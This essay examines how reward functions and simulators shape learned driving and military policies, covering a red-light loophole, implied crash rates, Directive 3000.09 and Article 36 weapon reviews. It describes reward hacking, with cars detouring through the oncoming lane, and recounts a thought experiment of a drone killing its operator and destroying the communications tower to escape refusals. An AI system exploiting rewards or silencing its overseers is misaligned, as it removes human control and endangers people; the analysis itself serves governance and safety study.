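Whether it pays to obey a red light depends on more than the penalty for running it. Suppose a Tartu car is about to reach a waypoint worth 0.25 points just beyond a light, and waiting would delay it by 5 seconds, or 50 steps. Assume a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The delayed reward is then worth 0.25 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.15, and the gain from running the light is:

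0.25 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.10

If the penalty is below 0.10, a policy gets the most reward by running the light. In the Tartu training, the penalty varies evenly between 0 and 1, so about one driver in ten would get more reward by running it.

The example ignores the risk of a crash, the comfort and lane terms, and the roughly 0.01 points that a car earns by moving for five seconds instead of standing still. It also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which it rarely does. Two other simplifications have a larger effect. First, the example counts only the delay to the next waypoint, but a wait delays every later waypoint too. With eight waypoints at five-second intervals, the gain rises to 0.25 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰), or about 0.25. Second, the example assumes a discount factor of 0.99, while Rowe and colleagues, who extended the same simulator, use 0.999. The table shows the break-even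 penalty in each case.

| Discount factor per step | One waypoint delayed | Eight waypoints delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The largest value is about twenty times the smallest, although the red-light rule is the same in all four cases. An official who asked a manufacturer only for the size of the penalty would not learn whether it was big enough.

In the CARLA tests, the Tartu cars drove with a red-light penalty of 1, well above every value in the table, so driving straight over the line was not worthwhile. The detour through the oncoming lane could lose points under the lane terms, but it incurred no red-light penalty. Raising that penalty to 10 would not have helped, because a car taking the detour did not touch the line that triggers it.

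### Implied crash rates

Similar arithmetic shows how many times a car can crash before its reward function favours staying parked over driving. Knox and colleagues did this calculation in 2021 for published research on learned driving. Their results predate large-scale self-play and are now out of date, but the method is still useful. It is one of eight checks, which also cover loopholes, missing outcomes, outcomes that the formula counts twice, and reward shaping that isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues were confident that the reward in 13 of 19 publications included shaping, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Such a penalty discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

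The simplest check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash, yet seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored it higher.

The next check adds a third trip, on which the car arrives safely. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when:

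G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives the lowest success rate at which the reward function favours driving. At that rate, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash, plus half a trip before the crash, so it travels (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) trip lengths per crash. Suppose a one-kilometre trip earns 1 point, parking earns 0 and a crash loses 9. Then p is 0.9, and driving beats parking once the car averages 9.5 kilometres per crash. For this threshold to match the average US driver's 829,000 kilometres per crash, a crash would have to lose about 829,000 points.

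Even by the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would have been acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

Developers can object that a very large crash penalty teaches an inexperienced policy not to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty could start small and rise to its proper value as the driving improves.

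A more serious difficulty is that a policy may drive far better than its reward requires. Gigaflow would probably fail the check too. Even with its strictest weights, a car loses 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second and earns 1 for reaching a goal, so ignoring the smaller terms, a car that reached five goals for every crash would outscore a parked one. The policy nevertheless went 3 million kilometres between incidents, presumably because avoiding a crash in that simulator usually requires giving up almost no reward. The implied crash rate matters when safety and progress conflict, as when a car can either wait indefinitely behind a parked lorry or edge out into a blind bend. In such cases, the ratio of 4 to 1 amounts to a judgement about acceptable risk that few engineers would want to defend in public.

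### Driving among strangers

A policy trained only with copies of itself can come to depend on their cooperation. The Tartu cars sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both braked in time, but neither moved again. These deadlocks, along with hesitation in tight turns, left the Tartu cars stuck in 17 per cent of the CARLA scenarios.

Distelzweig and colleagues measured this dependence in their 2026 benchmark and found that collisions rose roughly tenfold when policies met simple rule-following drivers. The gap widened when the team tried the obvious remedy of a better reward, adding terms for comfort and lane-keeping. The crash rate was highest among replayed recordings of human drivers. That result is partly an artefact, because a replayed car follows its recorded path and cannot brake to avoid a collision.

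Gigaflow again did better. Among rule-following drivers in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Its developers blame the policy for five of them and attribute the rest to erratic behaviour by the rule-following drivers or to scenes that began with vehicles overlapping. They were judging their own system, but even the raw collision rate of 0.43 per cent is about a fifth of the Tartu Transformer's 2.20 per cent. Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning, which exposes the policy to many kinds of driver. They add that it takes an enormous amount of training and that designers must choose the range from which the program draws the weights, instead of the weights themselves. Gigaflow's developers decided how many drivers would be blind or reckless, and that decision probably affects safety as much as any penalty does.

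The rule for what happens to a car at the end of its trip also shapes the traffic. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, describe earlier systems that rewarded cars only for reaching their goal and then removed them from the scene. This gave the cars an incentive to accelerate unnaturally so as to arrive sooner, and the traffic thinned out as they disappeared, which made the remaining driving easier. As a correction, Chang and colleagues add a reward at every step for actions that a model of human driving considers likely:

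r = r_task + α · log π_ref(a | s)

Here r_task is the ordinary reward, π_ref(a | s) is the probability that the human model assigns to action a in situation s, and α sets the weight given to resembling humans. The realism score rose from 0.710 to 0.741 on a test that compares simulated traffic with real recordings. With this method, someone also has to decide whose driving the model should learn from. It would learn different things about pedestrians from drivers in Phoenix than from drivers in Naples.

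Pedestrians are a weak point of Gigaflow. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play system, points out that all of Gigaflow's road users share the same equations of motion, so a pedestrian is in effect a tiny, very agile car. A car trained only with these pedestrians might misjudge a real person, who can stop suddenly or step sideways. *SHRED* gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards, goals and ways of moving.

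### Choosing the driver after training

With reward conditioning, someone has to choose the reward weights the car will drive with once training is over. Rowe and colleagues, who trained policies that steer by camera images, call their choice a "careful-driver" setting. It puts the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights at the top of their training ranges, but sets the penalty for speeding to zero. The simulator also defines the speed limit as the highest speed the human driver reached in the recording plus a margin, instead of using the posted limit. The careful driver gets the largest margin used in training, 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour).

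Setting the speeding penalty to zero may be harmless, because the camera-based policy learned by copying a simpler one whose speed the simulator capped directly. The finished cars drove gently in benchmark tests, though none of them has driven on a road. In reconstructed street scenes, their collisions happened at 1.95 metres per second on average, against 5.27 for a similar network that had learned by imitating human drivers. But this gentle driving lowered their scores in the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash. The cars often gave way and got stuck, and they scored 21.6 against 32.5 for the network trained by imitation. Finding out whether the speeding penalty matters would require switching it on and running the tests again.

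Most of the careful driver's numbers were used in earlier work. The nine reward weights it shares with Gigaflow are, apart from rounding, the ones Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used when they measured the distance between incidents. *Pictura* (2026), another simulator built on PufferDrive, also adopts Gigaflow's style of reward and conditioning. Copying a published setting is normal and usually wise in research. If a company does the same in a product, a number chosen for one experiment could govern thousands of cars without anyone there having considered it.

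Labels such as "careful" describe what the designers hoped for. Distelzweig and colleagues found that their cautious driver caused no fewer collisions than their normal one and gave a less comfortable ride. Its low speed limit and large following distance forced it to keep adjusting its speed.

The weights also have uneven effects. In the Tartu training, cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty above about 0.25 made no difference. An authority that ordered a manufacturer to double this penalty from 0.4 to 0.8 would probably achieve nothing. At least one car with a collision weight below 0.1 was involved in 49 per cent of crashes between vehicles, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs of cars include one. The other car's weight hardly mattered, so driving carefully gives a car only limited protection.

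A developer who is unsure which weights to choose may pick the ones with the best benchmark score, which leaves the decision to whoever designed the score. CARLA deducts nearly as much for running a red light as for hitting another vehicle. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, does not penalize running red lights. It deducts points for hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a light can improve a car's score. Distelzweig and colleagues have not yet included traffic lights or stop signs in their benchmark. A developer could tune a conditioned policy for nuPlan and, without ever considering red lights, produce a driver that runs them.

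### What companies have published

Companies are closely involved in this research. Apple presents the work of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues on its machine-learning site, and staff of Applied Intuition, Bosch and the truck developer Torc Robotics helped write the other papers. Waymo supplies recordings that several teams use for training or testing. These links do not show how any of the companies trains the software in its vehicles.

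PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that self-play lets its SuperDrive system rehearse difficult encounters with other drivers millions of times. On the road, the planner generates several possible paths. A safety layer called Guardrails, which is separate from the learned policy, screens them with collision checks and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one.

Such a layer is a sound precaution, because engineers can read and test its constraints without knowing how the policy was trained. But it stops a bad manoeuvre only if someone has written a constraint against it. With only a collision check, a truck could still get past a red light by driving in an empty oncoming lane. PlusAI's layer may well have a constraint against this, but someone would have had to think of it, just as someone in Tartu would have had to think of extending the red-light line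 across the oncoming lane.

Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid planner in which a conventional program proposes 15 paths and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. The learned policy takes over only if all 15 score zero, and the planner then tests that policy's preferred actions by simulating them one second ahead. In difficult scenes with rule-following drivers, the hybrid scored 57, compared with 45 for the learned policy alone and 24 for the conventional program. The learned policy therefore drives in the situations that the written rules cannot handle, which is where its training settings have the most influence.

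All the failures counted here happened in simulators, where the researchers had the recordings, the reward terms and the rules of the test. Even so, the Tartu team had to watch 110 red-light violations to separate the cars that were in violation because of how the test defined one from the cars that had exploited a loophole. To make the same distinction after a crash on a real road, an investigator would need the reward formula, the simulator's model of a traffic light and the weights the car was using at the time, because the vehicle's own recording would show only that it ran a red light.

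## Whether training choices count as military doctrine

Armed forces already have procedures for approving instructions on how to fight. Doctrine is the most general kind of instruction. NATO defines it as the fundamental principles by which military forces guide their actions, and adds that it is authoritative but needs judgement in application. US joint publications likewise state that a commander should follow them unless the commander judges that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise.

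More specific instructions sit below doctrine. Tactics are ways of arranging forces relative to each other, techniques are methods for doing a task, and procedures are fixed steps. Rules of engagement are orders on when forces may start or continue to use force. Training rules are the safety limits that pilots follow in practice combat, such as the 500-foot separation that Heron's simulated F-16s did not keep.

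| Kind of instruction | Who approves it in the United States | Room to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for joint doctrine, each service for its own | Some, in exceptional circumstances |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Usually a service or one of its commands | Wide for techniques, narrow for procedures |
| Rules of engagement | The Secretary of Defense for the standing rules, which commanders supplement for an operation | None, apart from self-defence |
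| Training rules | The service | None during practice |

As far as the published accounts show, nobody in any of these posts approved the reward functions in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

### The argument for treating rewards as doctrine

The case for requiring such approval has four steps:

1. Doctrine tells armed forces how to fight.
2. Rewards, simulated opponents and the rules that end an episode determine how a trained machine fights.
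3. These training design choices therefore do the work of doctrine.
4. Whatever does the work of doctrine should need the same approval as doctrine.

Doctrine tells forces how to fight, but mostly in broad terms. Joint publications do not normally set the odds at which a fighter pilot should attack. The 51 per cent odds at which Heron would attack are closer to the acceptable risk that an air commander sets for a mission, and a minimum separation belongs in the training rules. The argument is stronger if it covers every kind of instruction in the table.

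Training choices often have a large influence on how a machine fights, though designers can't always tell in advance which choices will. Lockheed Martin's shooters learned to attack head-on after the engineers removed one term from the reward. But training choices don't fully determine behaviour, because chance also affects training, some reward weights make hardly any difference, and a safety layer can override whatever the policy has learned.

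Whether training choices function as military doctrine is debatable. Pilots read doctrine and form habits by practising under an instructor. The reward function used to train a policy in simulation arguably resembles the instructor's marking scheme more than the doctrine manual, because the policy doesn't read doctrine. If so, "doctrine" is the wrong label, but there is still a case for requiring approval of these choices, because air forces approve their training syllabuses too. Scale also matters, because an instructor with odd preferences affects a few dozen pupils, whereas an air force could load the same policy into a thousand drones.

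The last step is false as stated. A missile's range and an aircraft's turning circle strongly affect how a force fights, but officials approve them as requirements when they buy the weapon, not as doctrine. That may work just as well. A more defensible conclusion is that when a training choice settles something that an approved instruction would settle for a human crew, someone with authority over that instruction should approve the result.

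### Judgement, requirements and speed

One objection is that doctrine guides people who can set it aside, while a reward function shapes behaviour directly. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so Ramos authorised fire, but it was the wrong place and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos had "decades of doctrine" to draw on, but the decision was still Ramos's, and Ramos took responsibility for it at once.

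This difference makes approval of training choices more important. A pilot who sees that a doctrine is about to cause a collision can work out what the doctrine was for and depart from it. A learned policy may cope with a situation it never practised, but not by reasoning about the purpose of its reward, so nothing in the policy corrects a mistake in the reward. Ramos wants humans to keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In those places there may be nobody on board to override bad behaviour the policy has learned.

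An engineer could also object that a reward is only a means of meeting a requirement that officials have already approved. This holds where the requirement is specific. But Heron's aircraft and Lockheed Martin's fought quite differently, and both would have met a requirement that only asked for an aircraft that wins dogfights. Where the requirement doesn't specify a behavior, the reward and the rest of the training determine it. Even a detailed requirement would probably not have covered the extra health that Lockheed Martin's engineers gave their aircraft in training.

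The practical objection is that nobody could approve every coefficient. A joint publication can easily take a year to write and agree on, while the X-62A's developers sometimes loaded revised software after take-off. Officers can't predict what a given weight will do, and even engineers usually have to retrain the policy to find out. Officers therefore can't be expected to approve coefficients, but they could approve something else.

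### Approving limits on behaviour

As with friendly fire, senior officers could set limits on behaviour and leave the weights to the engineers. Each limit would specify an event, its highest acceptable rate and the test conditions. For example, an air force might require that the aircraft come within 500 feet of another in at most 1 in 1,000 engagements against opponents the policy has never faced. The engineers could then change any weight, provided the retrained policy passed the test again.

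Such a limit is easy to check in a simulator and very hard to check in flight. If the true rate of violations is p and the engagements are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n engagements is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

That is about 3,000 engagements without a violation. If each of the X-62A's 21 flights had contained one engagement, the absence of violations would have shown only that the violation rate was below about 13 per cent. The evidence would therefore have to come mostly from simulation, with flights to check that the simulator is accurate.

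A limit also covers only the events that somebody thought to name. The officers who approve the limits should therefore also see a short description of the training. It should list what the reward and the simulator leave out, how many friendly losses cancel out a kill, and which opponents the machine trained against. Officers could judge all of this without knowing what any coefficient does.

Compliance with military norms is not easy to measure. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to create benchmarks for it. Contractors, including Lockheed Martin, are to build modelling environments that generate many variations of a military scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty. The benchmarks are meant to measure how hard a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it in line with military values. In a hypothetical series,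 a drone would have to decide whether to attack the same missile launcher in an empty desert, beside a busy road, and beside a clinic.

ASIMOV is meant to produce measurements, not weapons. If it succeeds, officers could set limits on ethical difficulty as well as on distances and loss rates. But scoring ethical difficulty also requires weights that someone has to choose.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

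The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012. The most recent published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to the design and development of autonomous weapons as well as their use, so in principle it covers the training of a weapon's control policy. But it has no provision on rewards or simulated opponents. It uses "training" only to refer to the training of people, and mentions simulation only as a way of testing software.

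The directive also treats doctrine as guidance for people. It requires the services to develop doctrine and procedures for their autonomous weapons, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to develop joint doctrine. These are meant to help commanders and operators understand what the machine can and cannot do, and exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A service could meet this duty with an excellent operator's manual even if no officer had looked at the reward function.

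Outside a few exempt categories, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for its use, including the logic for selecting and engaging targets, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They could reasonably ask for the reward function, but they don't have to, and the final trained policy may not exist yet. Rewards from earlier research may already be well established by then, because formal development starts only after the technology has matured.

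The Department of Defense directive comes closest to addressing training in the ethical principles it incorporates. The principle of traceability requires relevant staff to understand how developers built the system, with auditable "design procedures and documentation". A reward function is surely part of a design procedure, so the directive does apply to training. It requires an auditable record of training choices but does not require anyone to approve them.

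The directive also leaves unclear when a retrained weapon needs a new senior review. A modified weapon needs one if its "system algorithms" differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Doubling a penalty and retraining could change hundreds of thousands of numbers in the learned policy while leaving the learning method the same. The directive doesn't say whether "algorithms" means the policy or the method, or how large a difference is substantial. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, so retraining will probably be frequent. Changes after initial operational testing require further tests, mainly to check that critical safety features still work. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

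The testing rules are stronger. Tests must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt, and testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". They might well find a habit like Heron's near misses, but they would still have to decide whether it was a failure. The directive defines failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended or designed, so an aircraft that does what its reward encouraged may not have failed. The directive also calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", the same kind of trade-off that reward weights make, but it does not set the level. That level could be set in the key performance parameters, the most important measures that a weapon has to meet. The Chairman already assesses these, and they could include limits on behaviour.

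Written doctrine can determine whether a weapon needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Their exemption depends on people following the written rules, regardless of what the software has learned to do.

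Outsiders can't check whether reviewers ask about rewards in practice. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials on ten military AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is tiny and some projects were at an early stage. A more significant finding is that the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, so it could give little help to anyone who wanted to audit a reward function.

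### A pending revision and a new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

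The order's stated aims suggest little interest in how weapons learn. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions that autonomous weapons should respect the chain of command. Senator Ruben Gallego worries that the update will weaken existing rules. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

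Congress may write its own rules. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would direct the Pentagon to update the directive but leaves it more discretion than the Senate's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would turn many of the directive's duties into law. Under the bill, operators and commanders would review doctrine every quarter, and the military would keep records of each system's "decision logic". It's unclear what such a record would contain for a neural network, though a reward function might be its most readable part.

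The bill would also make a designated commander accountable for every engagement, however much the AI contributed. That commander could have to answer for a reward function that someone else chose years earlier. One clause calls for the commander's control over the weapon's "development" as well as its use, which might include training, but there may be no commander to designate at that stage.

A new command could make it clearer who should approve training choices. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. In *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Oliverio (2026) reports that he did so partly because military purchasing was not keeping up with technology. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) describes a plan for the command to start operating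 by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to ask Congress for "service-like authorities", and the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo's milestones cover staffing, legislation and the choice of a commander, but not doctrine.

The closest precedent is US Special Operations Command, which has legal authority to develop its own doctrine and tactics. Directive 3000.09 lists it with the services among the organisations that design autonomous weapons and write doctrine for them. If the new command gets similar powers, one officer could be responsible for both the drones' training and the doctrine manuals. That officer would clearly be the person to approve a reward function, but would also be under pressure to field drones quickly.

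NATO has less control over training, because its members ratify common doctrine but mostly develop and buy their own weapons. Its 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of explainability and traceability, under which AI applications should be understandable through reviews of methods, sources and procedures. Like the US directive, the principle requires that someone be able to find out how developers built a system, but it doesn't require an officer to approve the rewards used to train it.

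### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. He said that after its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send orders.

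Some news outlets reported this as a real test. The Air Force said it had conducted no such simulation, and Hamilton explained that the story was a thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but it can help identify who would have made the choices behind such behaviour.

Suppose there are 20 sites worth 1 point each and the operator refuses strikes on 6 of them. An obedient drone scores 14, and a drone that kills the operator and strikes every site scores 20. A penalty of 10 for killing the operator lowers the second drone's score to 10, below the obedient drone's. A penalty of 5 lowers it only to 15, which is still higher. A drone that destroys the tower instead scores 20 in both cases, because nobody attached a penalty to that.

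The designer could end the episode whenever the link fails, so that the drone earns no more points. The designer could also award a point for obeying a refusal, which removes the gain from silencing the operator but might encourage the drone to propose targets that the operator is likely to refuse. A lock outside the drone's learned policy could also block every strike that lacks a valid approval. In the story, the drone can still fire after the link fails, so someone must have decided to allow that. Someone must also have included the operator and the tower in the simulator and made it possible for a missile to destroy them.

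If the project had worked like the AlphaDogfight Trials, engineers would have made all these choices. Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior approval for an early experiment, because its reviews begin only with formal development. The Senate bill deals with one of the choices by barring an uncrewed weapon that has lost contact from selecting and engaging targets unless an authorised operator had selected them beforehand. But if the operator had selected all 20 sites at the start of the mission and later refused 6, it is unclear whether those 6 would still count as selected.

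## Legal review of weapons trained in simulation

Armed forces can rewrite their own doctrine and directives, but most countries also have a treaty duty to check whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The most relevant rules are those of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, but the check covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law.

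More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports that fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews. That figure comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*. Some states may review in secret, but the gap is too wide for secrecy alone to explain.

No international body reviews the legality of weapons. Some governments proposed one during the drafting, but the idea won little support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Each state therefore reviews its own weapons through a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field.

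The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the Article 36 duty to review new weapons. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Buchan argues that a different customary duty, to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law, still obliges every state to review weapons before fielding them. But this duty doesn't require review during study and development, when engineers make most training design choices.

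### The traditional review

Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes the usual procedure in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). It has four steps:

1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare that needs a review.
2. Check whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts it, as a treaty protocol does for blinding lasers.
3. If not, check the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects.
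4. Apply any further limits from national policy.

The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The review normally leaves out the three main rules on targeting. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at military targets. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Commanders and soldiers have to apply these rules because whether an attack meets them depends on circumstances that a reviewer can't know in advance. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a guide from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, includes a US government statement describing the same division, in which lawyers first check whether a new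 weapon is unlawful in itself and later check each operation that uses weapons.

This works for a rifle but less well when software does part of the soldier's job. A real aircraft with Heron's dogfighting policy would probably pass all four steps, because its gun is ordinary and no treaty bans autonomous fighters. Nobody would have asked how it chooses what to shoot. Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, concludes that this omission makes the traditional review insufficient for autonomous weapons.

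### Whether the review covers training choices

The wording of Article 36 favours including rewards and simulated opponents in the review, because engineers choose them during study and development, when the duty already applies. Buchan counts research as study even when a state pays companies or universities to do it, although an early review can be light. Switzerland is a party to the protocol, and its defence procurement agency took part in the research that set a penalty of 2 points for shooting down a friendly aircraft. On Buchan's reading, that work might already have called for a brief review, though it is doubtful whether a two-dimensional simulator for exploring tactics counts as a new weapon.

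A further reason to review the training is that an autonomous weapon's policy may pick the target, and it learned how to do so in the simulator. An army that reviews a rifle can ignore how its soldiers learned to shoot, because it trains and disciplines them separately. An autonomous weapon's training in simulation is the nearest thing it has to a soldier's instruction in the law.

The argument against reviewing training settings is that Article 36 concerns the use of a weapon, and a reward function is neither deployed with the aircraft nor used against an enemy. A lawyer who reviews an artillery shell examines its effects, not the machine tools that made it. Training settings are also an unreliable guide to behaviour, since the same settings can produce different policies and some weights make no difference. On this view, testing the finished policy would be enough.

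The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. The reviewer has to approve the weapon's behaviour, not its reward function, but needs the training files to know which behaviour to test. Anyone aware that the red-light line in the Tartu simulator covered only one lane would have known to test whether cars used the other lane. Likewise, a reviewer who learns that a drone's simulator contained no ambulances should ask for tests with ambulances. The review should therefore consider training choices as evidence of how the weapon will behave.

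The definitions also suggest that legal review does not extend to the simulator. Buchan treats sensors and software as part of a weapon system if they are critical to an attack. That includes the learned policy of a drone that selects targets, but not the simulator in which the policy was trained. "Means of warfare" is a wider category. Buchan counts Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected militants as possible targets for people to approve, as a means of warfare because it directly affects offensive capability. A reading broad enough to cover a training simulator would also cover the simulators in which human pilots learn to fly. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) excludes intangible software from the category, but argues that the duty to take precautions still requires a legal review of targeting software.

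### What reviewers need to understand

In Buchan's view, reviewers must be able to understand "the training processes that have been carried out", test results and computer modelling. They don't have to be engineers, but for a learned policy they will usually need help from technical experts, including the contractor's.

Even experts may be unable to explain why a neural network acts as it does. Buchan warns that a weapon's excellent record of telling combatants from civilians may be due more to luck than to judgement. Pure luck is unlikely over thousands of tests. It is more plausible that the policy relies on a cue that works only in the simulator. If every military vehicle there is green and every civilian one is white, the policy can score perfectly by classifying vehicles by colour, then attack a green tractor in real use. More tests in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake,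 but a list of the vehicles in it might.

If the experts can't satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as defensive use only, use only in stable environments, or direct human control throughout. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, the state may have to give up the weapon. In one of Buchan's examples, an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use.

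The legal review should become more thorough as a project moves from study to development, and a shorter review may be enough just before the weapon enters service. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another government's findings. A small country that buys a drone trained abroad therefore has to find out for itself what the simulator contained.

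### Copeland's functional review

Copeland proposes adding a functional review to the four traditional steps. This review examines the software, in particular whether it can perform targeting functions in compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. For each function, the reviewers identify the rules that apply, the standard of compliance and the settings in which the weapon will operate. They then obtain performance data and assess the legal risk in each setting, including any problems of reliability or explainability. They also decide how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it. The tests use realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, because a weapon may perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another.

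The process has three stages that span the weapon's life. In the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, reviewers decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in combat. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether it remains lawful in service.

The informative stage is the most useful for training choices because it comes early enough to influence them. A lawyer could point out that the simulator needs to include civilians, before the team spends months training without them. By the determinative stage, following the same advice would mean starting the training again. The functional review still examines targeting performance rather than the reward function, so whether anyone reads that function would depend on what data the reviewers request.

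Australia wrote the functional step into its internal guide, and in March 2024 Copeland announced a trial lasting 12 to 24 months. The trial should have ended by March 2026, but no results appear to be public. The Australian government convened an expert meeting in Geneva in March 2025, where officials compared national practices. The summary of the resulting report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), mentions no outcome of the trial. Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* advertises an Australian initiative to defence companies. The initiative promotes legal advice well before the formal review, much like the informative stage. None of this shows whether functional reviews have changed any weapon's design.

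### When a change calls for a fresh review

States describe the trigger for a new review differently. Under the widest test, in the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Belgium reviews a weapon again if a modification alters its function, according to a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the US Army, a modification by soldiers invalidates the earlier legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, as Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Buchan asks whether there has been a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel is not a material change, but altering defensive cyber software so that it can pursue an enemy into its own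 networks is.

Buchan rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review. Afina supports regular reviews, partly on the grounds that reinforcement learning systems go on learning in use, but the dogfighting and driving policies discussed so far stop learning before deployment. They change when engineers retrain them or alter a setting, so those are the occasions to consider for review.

Suppose a drone earns 1 point in training for destroying a military vehicle and loses w points for destroying a civilian one. Attacking raises its expected score when the chance that the vehicle is military exceeds w/(1 + w). If engineers lower w from 9 to 4 after the drone has been approved, the required certainty falls from 90 to 80 per cent. At the new threshold, one in five of the vehicles attacked would be civilian, compared with one in ten before. The drone should then have a new legal review, because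 its anticipated effects have changed even though its function has not.

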